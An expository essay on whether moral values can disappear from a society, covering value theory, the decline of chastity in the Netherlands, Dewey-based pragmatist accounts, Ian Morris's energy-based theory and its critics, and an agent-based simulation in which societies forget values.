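# Whether moral values can disappear from a society, and how value change is modelled

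## What it means for a society to hold a moral value, and to lose it

Moral values are general standards of what is good, such as honesty, justice or chastity, by which people judge actions, persons and states of affairs. The values people honour vary between societies and change over time. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists study these changes under names such as value change, moral progress and moral revolution (a deep and, in some accounts, rapid change in a society's moral outlook). Most of their work deals with values that arise, spread, or become more or less important. Whether a moral value can disappear altogether is less settled. Some philosophers think it can, once technology or social life leaves the value with no use, no people to carry it on, or no meaning that anyone can grasp. Others hold that values are permanent features of human life, or that a value stays valid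 after people have stopped honouring it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use "disappear" in different senses.

### Values, norms, attitudes and preferences

*Interdisciplinary Value Theory* (Steinert, 2023) distinguishes at least three uses of the word "value" in English, drawing on the philosophers William Frankena and Reinhard Pauls. A film can have value, meaning worth. A viewer can value the film. And a person can have values, meaning the standards by which she judges films, neighbours and governments. This report asks whether values in the third sense can disappear from a society.

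A value differs from a norm mainly in how widely it applies. The European Social Survey (2023), in the notes to its questionnaire on human values, gives the examples of honesty and obedience, which may matter at work or in school, in sport, business and politics, with family and with strangers. A norm is a specific rule of conduct, often backed by sanctions, such as the rule that a customer hands back excess change. Steinert (2023), in *Sociology and Value*, explains that the American sociologist Talcott Parsons distinguished the two by function, with values defining desirable ends and norms specifying how to reach them in concrete situations. People also tend to experience values as their own and norms as outside pressure. A norm can therefore disappear while the value behind it remains. For example, men no longer lift their hats to acquaintances, but this does not mean that respect has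 disappeared.

Attitudes are narrower still. They attach to particular objects, such as a politician or a tax, and change more easily than values. Steinert takes the distinction between preferences and values from the French sociologist Raymond Boudon. Someone who prefers tea does not think coffee drinkers are making a mistake, whereas someone who values honesty expects other people to value it too, and believes there are reasons that ought to convince them.

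Some sociologists doubt that the concept of a value is useful. Franz Adler argued in 1956 that action is the only observable part of a value, and that for scientific purposes the two are the same. John Levi Martin and Alessandra Lembo proposed in 2020 to replace values with interests, arguing that abstract principles do little to predict what people will do and that researchers use "value" as a placeholder for whatever causes behaviour. Steinert contrasts these views with those of Andrew Miles, who finds that values do predict action, and Stephen Vaisey, who thinks the criticism applies to Parsons but not to current research. Adler's proposal is awkward for the question of loss, because it implies that a society whose members admire honesty but lie all day has already lost honesty as a value, and it leaves no way to describe their hypocrisy.

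### Values in persons and values in societies

Psychologists mostly treat values as part of an individual's personality. The most influential theory of this kind is by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He derives them from three requirements that every human population faces: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating social life, and ensuring the survival and welfare of groups. He arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones such as power and achievement next to each other. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and tradition, conflict because an action that serves one tends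 to frustrate the other.

People rank Schwartz's ten values differently and may re-rank them. According to Schwartz, they usually give more importance to values their circumstances let them attain and less to those they cannot pursue. Power and security are exceptions, because hardship makes people care about them more. But the list itself stays fixed. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) concludes that on this theory values can change in relative importance, but no new ones can arise. By the same reasoning, none of the ten can disappear.

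Schwartz's list of ten basic values excludes less than it may appear to. He asked researchers in 18 countries to add items of local significance that they thought his survey had missed. The added items behaved like those for the existing ten values and yielded no further basic value. This is decent evidence that the list covers the societies of the late twentieth century, but it cannot show that no earlier society had an eleventh value, and Schwartz grants that nobody can test the list's completeness definitively. The number ten is also partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division of a continuous circle of values was "arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 values, using answers from 6,059 people in ten countries. The increase reflects a finer division of the circle rather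 than the appearance of new values.

Schwartz's ten basic values are so broad that he thinks nearly every specific value fits under one of them. Chastity would presumably go under tradition or conformity, so a society could drop it entirely and still contain plenty of people who care about tradition. In the theory, the broad motives are permanent, but particular moral values can come and go.

Sociologists and anthropologists more often treat values as facts about a group. The psychological article *Values* (2015) points out that researchers readily ascribe values to whole societies but rarely speak of a group's attitudes. According to Van de Poel, a value has public standing in a society when people cannot simply ignore it, because others expect them to respect it and will sanction them, or at least ask them to justify themselves, if they do not. A person may still promote such a societal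 value, support it only in words, or oppose it.

Ronald Fischer and Schwartz found that values vary much more within countries than between them, which is evidence against equating a society's values with what most of its members personally hold. *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings*, Schwartz's response, instead describes culture as a latent system of values that is external to individuals and that underlies and justifies a society's institutions. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert goes further, holding that a group can believe something that none of its members believes privately. In an example that Townsend discusses, one person asserts that a defensive war is justified, another assents, and the two now believe it as a body although neither does privately. Whether or not Gilbert is right, people can keep up a public standard that few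 of them privately endorse, so the public and private sides of a value need separate tests.

### Kinds of change, and the one that amounts to disappearance

In 1967 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed the ways in which a society's values change, and Nickel (2025) has revived his list in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*. People may acquire a value or abandon one. Redistribution changes which members of the society hold a value. Rescaling changes its rank among other values. Redeployment extends it to new things, as when people begin to ask for fairness in the treatment of animals. Restandardisation changes the standard for judging whether someone lives up to it, so a couple who lived together for a year before marrying might fail an older test of chastity but pass a newer one. A longer version of the list appeared in *Values and the Future*, which Rescher edited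 with Kurt Baier in 1969. Reason's review of the book gives the additions as emphasis, de-emphasis and the retargeting of how people put a value into practice.

Of these, only abandonment amounts to disappearance. In every other case some people still hold the value, though they may be different people, apply it to different things, or hold it less strictly or with less urgency. Disappearance is most easily confused with demotion, where a value becomes less important relative to others. A demoted value still settles a decision when no more important value conflicts with it. Someone who ranks kindness above honesty will lie to spare a friend's feelings but needs a reason like that to lie, whereas someone who has abandoned honesty needs no reason. Surveys that ask people to rank values can miss this difference, because demoted and abandoned values can both appear at the bottom of the ranking.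 Some definitions of value change don't distinguish them either. The entry for *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, covers both changes in people's values and changes in their priorities.

Demotion can end in abandonment if it goes on long enough, and so can restandardisation, if people relax the standard until nobody could fail to meet it.

According to Reason's review, Rescher thought that holding a value means being prepared to spend resources on it (time, money, effort, discomfort, or at the very least advocacy), and that the forces of change affect the value itself less than they affect people's holding of it. Rescher's "abandonment" is therefore something people do, but this does not settle whether they must give the value up privately or publicly, or what happens to the value afterwards.

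### Four things a society can lose

| Kind of loss | What it consists in | How one would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Hardly anyone personally holds the value any more | Ask people what matters to them, and see what they will give up for it |
| Standing | People no longer expect one another to respect the value or to justify themselves by it | See whether a breach calls for an excuse |
| Concept | People can no longer use or fully understand the idea that expressed the value | See whether they can apply the word to fresh cases |
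| Validity | The value stops giving anyone a reason, whatever people believe | No survey can settle it; it takes moral argument |

Chastity in a secular society is a good test case because the four answers lead to different conclusions about it. In the Netherlands, for example, a conservative sexual morality prevailed in the 1950s but gave way within a few decades.

Fewer Dutch people adhere to traditional sexual morality than before, but many still do. Van de Poel therefore repeats a warning by the Dutch ethicist Tsjalling Swierstra against overstating the change. By Rescher's measure, these people still hold the value, because they forgo something for its sake or at least speak up for it.

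Chastity has lost much more of its public standing than of its personal support. An unmarried couple who move in together in Amsterdam don't owe their neighbours an explanation, and a colleague who demanded one would be expected to justify asking. The two losses also happened at different times. Around 1963, when the contraceptive pill reached the country, traditional morality was still the public norm, but van de Poel cites evidence that people's personal values had already begun to shift. Chastity therefore had more public standing then than its private support would suggest, whereas today some people still live by it even though it has lost that standing.

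*What Kinds of Value Motives*, a study of 1,456 people in eight countries, gives some independent reason to distinguish a person's values from a society's. Participants reported which values they held and which values they thought people ought to hold. Personal values predicted moral attitudes for both individuals and whole cultures, while prescribed values predicted them only when the answers were averaged over each culture, as one would expect if those answers measure something collective. The study covers a broad contrast between openness to change and conservation at a single time, so it doesn't show how values are lost.

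Most people in a secular society can also still say what chastity is and follow a nineteenth-century novel whose plot depends on it, but it is less clear whether they fully understand the idea. Many now use "chaste" to mean "not having sex". In the Christian tradition, a married couple with six children could be chaste, because the virtue lay in the right ordering of desire, and abstinence was only one form of it. A speaker who finds that puzzling has kept the word but only part of the concept, which can be lost by degrees.

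A value might also lose its validity. Chastity is still valid if an unmarried person in Amsterdam has a reason to be chaste, even if she and everyone she knows would deny it. The first three losses are descriptive value change, a change in what people or societies in fact value. Loss of validity would be normative value change, a change in what is in fact valuable, if such a thing can happen. Klenk and van de Poel (2023) draw the same distinction by contrasting disagreement about value, where convictions conflict, with change in the values that those convictions are about. When a Dutch Calvinist of 1930 and her great-granddaughter disagree about chastity, at most one of them is right if values are fixed, but each may be right about her own time if the value itself has changed.

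Van de Poel doubts that this happened to sexual morality. He writes that people's views of what is acceptable have certainly changed, and probably their desires too, but this does not show that what is acceptable has changed. He sees no obvious factor that would justify such a change. Someone who thinks chastity was good because it kept children from being born without a father to support them could answer that reliable contraception is such a factor, and may conclude that the value has lost its purpose. Someone who thinks chastity was good as a form of self-command, or as obedience to God, would reject this argument. A third person may say that chastity was never morally binding, so it had no validity to lose. The three can disagree about this even if they agree on every fact about Dutch behaviour and belief.

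### One value or all of them, one group or everyone

When people gave up chastity, they lost one value but went on judging conduct. Nickel describes the usual account of the sexual revolution as a passage from one scheme of values, which included chastity and fidelity, to another that included sexual freedom and expression. If a society lost all moral values, people would no longer measure anyone's behaviour, including their own, against any general standard of the good. Even Max Weber's gloomy diagnosis of modernity does not go nearly that far. In Steinert's summary, Weber thought that science and technology had dissolved universal standards and left a plurality of values that no argument could reconcile. Schwartz's three requirements are a stronger reason to doubt that a society could lose all its values than that it could lose a particular one. As long as people have bodies, must coordinate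 and live in groups, it is hard to see how they could do without standards of any kind.

The other distinction is between a whole society and the groups within it. Nickel criticises what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which nearly everyone in a society swaps an old set of values for a new one. He argues that many evangelicals and many African Americans in the United States did not make the transition that the standard story describes. Black Americans had only recently and tenuously regained control over their own reproduction after slavery. Birth-limiting technologies reached them together with forced sterilisation and the stigmatising of Black fertility, and their values changed differently. A value can therefore disappear from a national average but keep both its adherents and its standing in a congregation, where people who break with it answer to their families and fellow believers.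 Schwartz allows for this in *Societal Value Culture*, where he observes that ethnic, religious, professional and family cultures influence people more directly than the culture of the whole society. A claim that a value has been lost has to specify the population. That is easy for the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, a people of about 400 whom the anthropologist Joel Robbins studied, but in a country of many millions the choice of population is often the main point in dispute.

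### Value change as something to simulate

Some researchers study these questions with computer simulations, programs in which they write simple rules for how a system changes from one moment to the next and run them to see what happens. In an agent-based model, the system consists of many simple actors, and the researcher studies how the whole system behaves. Each actor might hold several values, each with a strength that rises or falls as the actors meet problems or one another. The target phenomenon is the real-world pattern that the researcher wants the model to reproduce or explain. If the target is value change, the researcher asks whether a few stated rules are enough to produce, say, the gradual fading of one value and the sudden collapse of another. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024) find the existing philosophical theories of value change hard to compare, because each brings its own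 assumptions and rests on limited empirical material. A theorist who writes a program has to state those assumptions. However, "value change" may be too loose a category to reproduce, since van de Poel, following Boudon, holds that social scientists can explain particular value changes, such as the Dutch one, but that no general law governs them all. The modeller must also decide what the strengths represent. A strength that drops to zero can represent the last adherent giving up the value, or the last reproach from a neighbour. It can represent a loss of validity only if the modeller has already taken a position on what makes a value valid.

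## Why values might vanish when the problems they solve are gone

The most direct argument that a moral value can disappear comes from philosophers who think of values as tools. People make a tool for a job, and when the job no longer comes up, they tend to stop repairing the tool and teaching others to use it. If chastity is a tool for handling a certain kind of moral problem, it might disappear once the problem does. This view goes back to the American pragmatist John Dewey, who wrote about value between 1915 and 1939. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) bases its account of value change on his writings.

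### From an unsettling situation to a shared value

Dewey was more interested in valuation, the activity of valuing things, than in values themselves. He divided valuation into two stages. The first is prizing, an immediate and unreflective reaction, as when a hungry person sees bread and wants it. The second is appraisal, when she asks whether she ought to want it. He wrote in 1929 that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability."

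Dewey also gave little weight to the usual distinction between what is good as a means and what is good in itself. He allowed that one can draw it, but he held that every end is provisional and serves as a means to some further end, and that nobody can tell whether an end is desirable without considering what it takes to reach it. This makes it easier to conceive of a value disappearing. If honesty had no further use, someone who thinks it good in itself could say that it kept its value, but a follower of Dewey could not easily say so.

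Appraisal is part of a longer process that Dewey called inquiry. It starts with an indeterminate situation, one that feels unsettling or incomplete although nobody can yet say what is wrong. People then work out what the problem is. They take rules that worked in similar situations, treat them as hypotheses and reinterpret them to fit the new case. They judge what to do, and they do it. For Dewey a judgement of this kind includes the action, so it can create something of value. If the unease remains, they try again. When similar judgements keep settling similar situations, people carry the judgement over in abstract form, as a generalised value.

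Dewey used the word "value" for the immediate reaction, the product of judgement and the general idea. Van de Poel and Kudina use it only for the general idea, and define values as "evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences" and that people in a society share at least to some extent.

Their worked example is a lunch. Jane is very hungry, and there are four slices of bread for her and her brother Bob. Her immediate reaction is to want all four, but she also brings the value of justice to the table, and the tension between the two makes her stop and think. She concludes that she may take three, since she is hungrier than Bob and in his place would be content with one. (The authors concede that she might have asked Bob.)

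Van de Poel and Kudina describe five functions of values in this process. Values help people notice what is morally at stake in a situation, evaluate it, and work out what to do about it. For example, someone who cares about privacy will want a COVID-tracing app to store its data on the phone, not in a central database. Values also help people judge whether they have really resolved the problem, and help them justify a decision by connecting it with earlier judgements and those of others.

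### Google Glass, the right to be forgotten and sustainability

Van de Poel and Kudina use "value dynamism" to mean reinterpreting an existing value for one particular case, with no lasting effect on the general value. Jane's lunch is one example. A more public example is the response to Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and an internet connection, introduced in 2013. Google presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. This did not help people nearby, who could not tell whether a wearer was filming them in a locker room, at the cinema or on a date. Some spoke of "the end of privacy as we know it", which taken literally would mean the loss of a value, but people instead worked out new understandings of privacy that concerned forming an identity, being left alone in public and the line between remembering and forgetting.

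When a reinterpretation carries over to new situations and changes the general value, van de Poel and Kudina call it value adaptation. If Jane and many others keep finding that fair shares should follow need, their society may come to understand justice as distribution by need rather than equal distribution. Their real-world example is the right to be forgotten. The early internet was based on the idea of remembering everything forever, and people gradually discovered what that was like to live with. A teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photo with alcohol bottles in it, and someone who had long since served a sentence could find that the first search result for their name was the felony. After many private disputes and several prominent court cases, Europeans gained a right in 2014 to demand the removal of material that misrepresents them. Van de Poel and Kudina admit that this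 classification is debatable. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act had let people put some convictions behind them since 1974, so perhaps an old value had only found a new application. The wish to remember everything also survived, since it still applies to other information.

Value emergence is the appearance of a new value rather than a reworking of an older one. Van de Poel and Kudina's example is sustainability. Plato worried about the dangers of farming and mining, and the term dates from 1713, when Germans used it in connection with replenishing forests. Van de Poel and Kudina treat such early concerns as a proto-value, a response to local problems that people had not yet generalised. In the twentieth century, pesticides, nuclear accidents and worldwide industrialisation repeatedly raised the conflict between development and conservation, and after the Brundtland report of 1987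 sustainability became a standard that people apply almost everywhere. In his short summary of the article, *Understanding technology-induced value change*, Van de Poel (2022) adds explainability, which people began to ask for because machine-learning systems are opaque.

Van de Poel and Kudina do not name a fourth process, in which values disappear. They do describe changes in relative importance. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety gained importance relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare, then lost part of that gain. The other values were briefly demoted but did not disappear. One interpretation of a value can also replace another, though they add that both may survive side by side. They come closest to describing disappearance when they say that existing values can prove irrelevant or unproductive in a new situation. If a value proved so in one situation after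 another, people would stop using it.

### The argument for disappearance

That further step is in de Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, who turned the pragmatist account into a computer simulation. They noticed while building it that their simulated society could lose its values, which struck them as undesirable. In theory, they write, values might disappear once nobody needs the function they serve, and since that function is to deal with moral problems, they may disappear "if all moral problems are solved". Spelled out, the argument runs:

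1. Values exist to help people recognise and deal with moral problems.
2. People give up a tool once it has no use.
3. So a society without moral problems would have no values.
4. By the same reasoning, a value whose own problem has been solved should fade.

Step 3 may well be true and still not apply to any actual society. Van de Poel and Kudina think the process of inquiry is "probably endless", because each solution can unintentionally create new unsettling situations. For example, the internet made it easy to find things out about people, which also made it hard for people to leave embarrassing pasts behind. A society without moral problems is also difficult to describe. Either its members never want the same bread, or they want it and always divide it without complaint. In the second case, they still seem to have the value of justice.

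Step 4 is more interesting because people do solve particular problems. The claim that contraception has made chastity redundant relies on this kind of reasoning. But step 4 requires an assumption missing from the list, that each value has its own problem to solve. Dewey's generalised values are abstract, meaning that they aren't directly connected to any particular case. If cameras ended shoplifting, people would still need honesty in marriages, tax returns and laboratories. The argument is therefore strongest for narrow values such as chastity and very weak for honesty or justice. People can also apply an old value to a new problem, as the bystanders did with privacy when Google Glass appeared, so even a narrow value may outlast the problem it first addressed.

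De Wildt and van de Poel write that values can change once they no longer help people to recognise, analyse and resolve problems. This covers two cases, one in which the problem has gone and one in which the value deals with it badly. In the second case, people still have the problem, so they will look for something to replace the old value. For example, privacy as control over one's own data did not work for the people around Glass wearers, who responded by reinterpreting privacy. The argument gives a reason to expect a value to vanish without a successor only when the problem itself has gone.

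### Testing the premises

Step 1 has to mean that values exist *only* to deal with moral problems, because values that also do other things may survive for those reasons. De Wildt and van de Poel note that values can give a group a shared identity, contribute to social stability, align people's intentions with their actions, and help individuals form an identity or cope with challenges that all humans face. They set these functions aside to concentrate on moral evaluation. This is a sensible way to keep the model simple, but it doesn't show that the other functions are unimportant.

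Where there were no inns, a traveller turned away at nightfall could die, and a duty of hospitality helped prevent this. Hotels have mostly solved the problem, but a people who pride themselves on hospitality can go on honouring it as part of who they are, and a host who neglects a guest may still lose face. A strict sexual code can work similarly for a congregation. If it helps members recognise one another and feel distinct from outsiders, it will do so better as outsiders abandon it, so the value's disappearance from the wider society would strengthen its hold on the group.

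Some theorists would reject step 1. De Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge that other scholars see an intrinsic connection between values and human agents, and so consider a society without values impossible even in theory. Moral realists, who think that values hold whatever anyone believes or needs, would deny that values are tools.

Step 2 raises the question of what counts as having no use. If nobody steals in a village, the reason may be that the villagers are honest, in which case honesty is still useful there. People can let a value go with little harm if something else, such as good locks, has removed the problem, but if the value itself keeps the problem away, the problem will return. The simulation offers some support for this, since societies that remembered their values for longer had less severe moral problems.

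The villagers would also be slow to see what had happened. On the pragmatist account, people need values to notice what is morally at stake. A society that has lost the relevant value therefore faces what de Wildt and van de Poel call a latent moral problem, a harm or conflict that its members do not recognise as a moral problem until it becomes too severe to ignore.

This objection is often a good reason to keep a value that seems unnecessary, but people may discard it anyway. The villagers may not know that their honesty is what prevents theft. They may stop teaching their children about honesty because the subject never comes up, and discover their mistake when things start to go missing. So values could still disappear, but the objection counts against a more comfortable version of the theory, in which a value fades only when it is no longer needed.

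Habit can preserve a value after the problem it solved is gone. De Wildt and van de Poel discuss the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout was meant to stop typewriters from jamming. Computers don't jam, and the layout is allegedly slower and harder on the muscles than the alternatives, but so many people have learned it that typing courses still teach it as the standard. They use the keyboard as an example of technological lock-in, but something similar could easily happen to a value with public standing. People learn such a value from others who expect them to respect it, and anyone who drops it alone faces disapproval, however little use people still have for it.

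How long habit alone can sustain a value is an empirical question. Step 2 sets no time limit, so its defenders can always say that a surviving value has not faded *yet*. The claim is testable only if it specifies how fast people forget a value they don't use. De Wildt and van de Poel's simulation has a setting for this rate, but they vary it between runs and do not estimate it from any real society.

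### Morris on foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

A functional theory on a much larger scale comes from the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He covers the last twenty thousand years and argues that the way a society gets its energy decides, in the long run, which values its members will hold. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a critical review of the book, quotes his definition of values as "adaptive traits, which people adjust to maximize their effectiveness" at group survival. The scheme has three stages, with very rough figures for energy:

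| Society | Energy per person per day | Attitude to hierarchy | Attitude to violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | About 20 megajoules | Against most kinds | Fairly tolerant |
| Farmers | From about 20 to 150 megajoules | In favour | Less tolerant |
| Fossil-fuel users | About 500 megajoules | Against most kinds, though they accept some inequality of wealth | Very intolerant |

Morris sums up his argument as "each age gets the thought it needs". Foragers move about and own little, so anyone a would-be chief pushes around can camp elsewhere. Farmers have to stay put and need a division of labour, and a farming society whose members accept their rank can organise larger works and armies than its neighbours. Industrial societies do better when workers can move freely between jobs and earn enough to buy what the factories make.

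Dewey's inquirers change their values by thinking about a problem. Morris also credits people with common sense, but on his theory competition would cause much of the change even if nobody understood it, because societies with unsuitable values lose to their rivals or copy them. His theory therefore explains the loss of values that put a society at a disadvantage better than the loss of values that have merely become pointless. A pointless value does a society little harm, and a rival gains almost nothing by lacking it.

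Morris's best example of loss is the decline of deference, a value whose public standing collapsed after its economic basis had gone. Eighteenth-century European reformers who went into the countryside were astonished to find that peasants mostly thought it right that a few people were rich and strong and the rest poor and weak. Few people in industrial societies would say so today. He explains the decline of forced labour in a similar way. Once rising wages drew in millions of free workers, he argues, employers had less need of serfs and slaves, who could rarely afford manufactured goods anyway.

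The history of equality is a harder case for Morris. By his own account, farmers gave up the foragers' hostility to rank for about ten thousand years, and then industrial societies took it up again. Ranalli (2016) argues in *Fueling Value Change* that people evolved both a will to power and an urge to resist it, and that both recur in every kind of society, with resistance appearing, for instance, in egalitarian religions and peasant wars. If so, some people still valued equality even after it lost its standing in most farming societies. Ranalli also points out that Morris chose to study hierarchy and violence, on which the three ages differ sharply, and left out autonomy and security, which people seem to have cared about in all three.

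It is also doubtful that energy is the cause. Athens and Venice had comparatively egalitarian values long before the age of coal. Morris attributes this to the extra energy they drew from trade. Ranalli thinks that merchant societies encourage initiative and free thinking however much energy they consume, and that social organisation explains values better. He adds that herding peoples set themselves up as ruling classes over farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and elsewhere, so farming societies often contained two sets of values. The classicist Richard Seaford, one of four respondents in the book, also thinks that Athens is too important to treat as a mere qualification. Morris answers that all scholarship simplifies and that the only question is how much simplification a problem requires.

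An anecdote in the book shows how easily practice and value get confused. Morris and a companion went to Kenya determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid porters, but they could not fend for themselves and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris concludes that life in a farming society had obliged him to accept hierarchy. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, and that Morris had depended on the labour of poorer countries in England too, where he could not see it. A simpler objection is that hiring a cook does not show that Morris had stopped valuing equality, because he may have acted against a value he still held.

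The Humanist's review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* warns that Morris's slogan, "each age gets the thought it needs", risks being a tautology. The warning is fair if the only evidence that an age needed a thought is that people had it, and it also applies to the pragmatists. Anyone who claims that a value survived because it was useful has to say what it was useful for before looking at whether it survived.

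### When people learn what their values are for

In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, another of the four replies, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) distinguishes the values a society holds from those it ought to hold. Morris thinks this distinction is empty. Korsgaard suggests that ideology began to distort people's view of what is really valuable when farming first allowed some people to amass property and power, and that we are only now starting to recover. On her view, most farmers stopped honouring equality, although it remained as valid as before.

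Morris dismisses the idea that a wicked elite could have fooled canny farmers for ten thousand years. This is a persuasive reply to a theory of deliberate trickery. But people can sincerely accept a hierarchy they grew up in even if nobody tricked them and the hierarchy isn't good for them. Ranalli similarly accuses Morris of confusing which society will win the competition with which society one would want to live in. Ancient Rome, for example, lasted for centuries even though life there was bad for its slaves.

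A theory like Morris's also runs into a difficulty if people come to believe it, because they may drop values they now see as merely useful. A peasant who thinks it right to obey his lord has a reason to obey even when it means a great sacrifice. If he learns that obedience is "right" only in the sense that farming societies with obedient peasants outcompete the others, he may well ask why he should be the one to make that sacrifice. If he and his neighbours stop obeying for that reason, the value disappears even though it is as useful as ever. The four-step argument leaves out this kind of loss, because it covers only values that disappear once they are no longer useful.

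Dewey's theory is less exposed to this difficulty than Morris's. People often hold a value for reasons other than group survival, whereas they feel the problems in Dewey's account themselves. If Jane learns that justice helps her and Bob get through lunch without a quarrel, she has learned something in its favour. Some of the difficulty remains, because some values work best when people don't think of them as tools. For example, others can't rely on the promises of someone who keeps them only as long as he finds it useful. Whether people would give up a value on learning what it is for is an open question for psychologists. Many parents, for instance, accept an evolutionary explanation of parental love and go on loving their children.

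## A simulation in which societies forget their values

The pragmatist argument does not establish how fast people forget a value they no longer use. De Wildt and van de Poel let the user of their simulation vary this. Before each run, the user sets the society's value memory on a scale from 0 to 100, then observes how well the society copes with its moral problems. Most earlier simulations that included values assigned them to individuals, often using Schwartz's list, or treated them as fixed criteria for a decision. In this simulation, values belong to the society as a whole, and they appear, gain importance and vanish in response to the technologies people use.

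### Needs, technologies, problems and values

An illustration of the program shows ten needs and twenty technologies, with hearts marking the four values and warning signs marking the five moral problems. The agents move among these, and time passes in steps called ticks.

An agent with a need, such as energy, chooses among the technologies that can meet it. It prefers one that the society's values make acceptable and that agents have used often, because agents become more efficient with practice. Using a technology may cause a moral problem as a side effect. Each problem has a severity between 0 and 10, and each use may increase it by an amount that depends on the technology and on how practised the agents are.

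The scale of severity has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the problem doesn't yet exist. Between the two, it exists, but the agents perceive it only if their society has a value suited to that kind of problem. Above the higher one, they perceive it whatever their values, so a society without a suitable value can still act, but only later.

An agent that perceives a problem can respond in three ways. With value dynamism, it raises the importance of the matching value for a certain number of ticks, after which the importance returns to its earlier level. With value adaptation, it raises the importance permanently. Both responses create the value if the society lacks it, and both can make a previously acceptable technology unacceptable. With innovation, the agent tries to invent a technology that suits the society's present values, and success depends partly on luck. Innovation was not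 among the responses in van de Poel and Kudina's account of value change. De Wildt and van de Poel added it so that values and technologies could influence each other.

The user controls six settings:

| Setting | What it fixes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity for value dynamism | The chance that an agent responds to a problem by raising a value temporarily | 0 to 1 |
| Propensity for value adaptation | The chance that it raises a value permanently | 0 to 1 |
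| Propensity for innovation | The chance that it tries to invent something | 0 to 1 |
| Openness to change | How fast values change, and how likely agents are to find new technologies | 0 to 100 |
| Value memory | How slowly the society forgets an unused value | 0 to 100 |
| Maximum need change | How far needs can suddenly rise or fall | 0.5 to 4 |

Openness to change covers both moral flexibility and inventiveness, so a result about "open" societies may be due to either.

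### The rule for forgetting

A value may disappear, according to de Wildt and van de Poel, if the moral problems related to it have not occurred for some time, and value memory affects how quickly this happens. Their article states the rule in words and leaves the details to the program's code, which de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) made public as *Data supplementary to the paper 'Modelling value change; An exploratory approach'*. The words fit at least two rules. The society might keep a value at full importance until the time since its last problem passes some limit, which is longer when value memory is higher, and then drop it all at once. Or the value's importance *w* might shrink a little in every tick without a problem,

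*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − *d*,

where *d* is smaller when value memory is higher, until *w* reaches zero. Under the second rule a value goes through demotion on its way out, and under the first it doesn't. Under both, a society with a longer memory has more values at any given moment, and the main result depends on that.

Agents seem to lose values in a second way, since a value that an agent creates through value dynamism later returns to its initial level of zero.

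Van de Poel and Kudina named no process by which values disappear, so forgetting is not part of the theory that the program represents. De Wildt and van de Poel justify the forgetting rule by the general functionalist idea that people drop what they don't use. They warn that it is often difficult to tell whether a result comes from the pragmatist account or from the further assumptions they needed to build the model, but the disappearance of values comes from one of those assumptions.

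The rule can also make a society forget a value because that value is working. As the article words it, a value is in use when its problem occurs, but values in the program also steer agents away from technologies that would cause problems. If sustainability keeps everyone from using coal, the environmental problem doesn't occur, and the society begins to forget sustainability. The honest villagers who never think about honesty because nobody steals are in the same position. A programmer could avoid this by counting a value as used whenever it rules out a technology that an agent would otherwise have chosen. Societies would then forget only the values that don't affect anyone's choices, which is closer to the pragmatist argument.

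The kind of loss the program represents is unclear. When a value's importance drops to zero, agents no longer judge technologies by it, which resembles a loss of public standing. They also lose the ability to notice the problem early, which is more like losing a concept. In real societies, one of these losses can happen without the other, as it has with chastity in the Netherlands. Loss of adherence has no counterpart in the program, because the agents have no values of their own.

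For the same reason, one group of agents cannot keep a value that another group has dropped. De Wildt and van de Poel list this as a limitation of the model. It means that every value change in the program fits what Nickel calls the Simple Change Model. Nickel also describes other patterns, including one in which people take up values for a new activity without giving up any they already had. In his example, a Californian teenager in the 1990s discovers the internet and, with many others like him, comes to value open access and playful affiliation online, while his parents don't understand computers. The program could represent open access becoming a value, but only for the whole society at once.

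### Coal, nuclear power and wind

De Wildt and van de Poel illustrate the program with an example about energy. Their example ends after sustainability emerges as a value and wind power turns out to have side effects, but one can continue it by hand until the society forgets sustainability and has to rediscover it. Suppose, for illustration, that the two thresholds are 3 and 7.

A society values safety and reliability, and it can get its energy from coal or nuclear power. Nuclear power does badly on safety, so the agents burn coal. Each use slightly increases the severity of an environmental problem. The problem begins to exist at a severity of 3, but neither of the society's values is suited to it, so nobody perceives it and the agents keep burning coal. At 7, the damage is undeniable. An agent responds with value adaptation, and the society acquires the value of sustainability.

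Coal is now less acceptable than before, and nuclear power may be more acceptable. Another agent responds to the problem with innovation, inventing wind power, and the agents switch to it. The example leaves out the doubts that a society that valued reliability might have about wind. Wind turbines spoil the landscape and their noise may harm people's health, so the society may acquire further values in time. Suppose the environmental problem meanwhile subsides because nobody is burning coal.

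What happens next depends on value memory. If it is short, the society soon forgets sustainability and coal becomes acceptable again, since it never conflicted with safety or reliability. Some agents return to coal, which they have had plenty of practice using. The severity of the environmental problem passes 3 without anyone perceiving it, as before. At 7 the agents perceive it, and sustainability returns. If value memory is long, coal stays unacceptable and the agents keep using wind. If a new invention brings the environmental problem back, they will perceive it at 3. The society with short memory therefore suffers the harm between 3 and 7 repeatedly, while the society with long memory may suffer it only once.

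In this program, a society can always recover a lost value. Even if nobody taught the value to the young or wrote it down, the society can create a new one suited to the same problem as soon as that problem is bad enough. A single agent can do this in one response, but outside the program it can take much longer, as it did with sustainability. If people find it hard to recover a lost value, the program understates the damage done by forgetting. It also leaves out the possibility that people see the harm clearly but respond with a different value, so that the old one never comes back.

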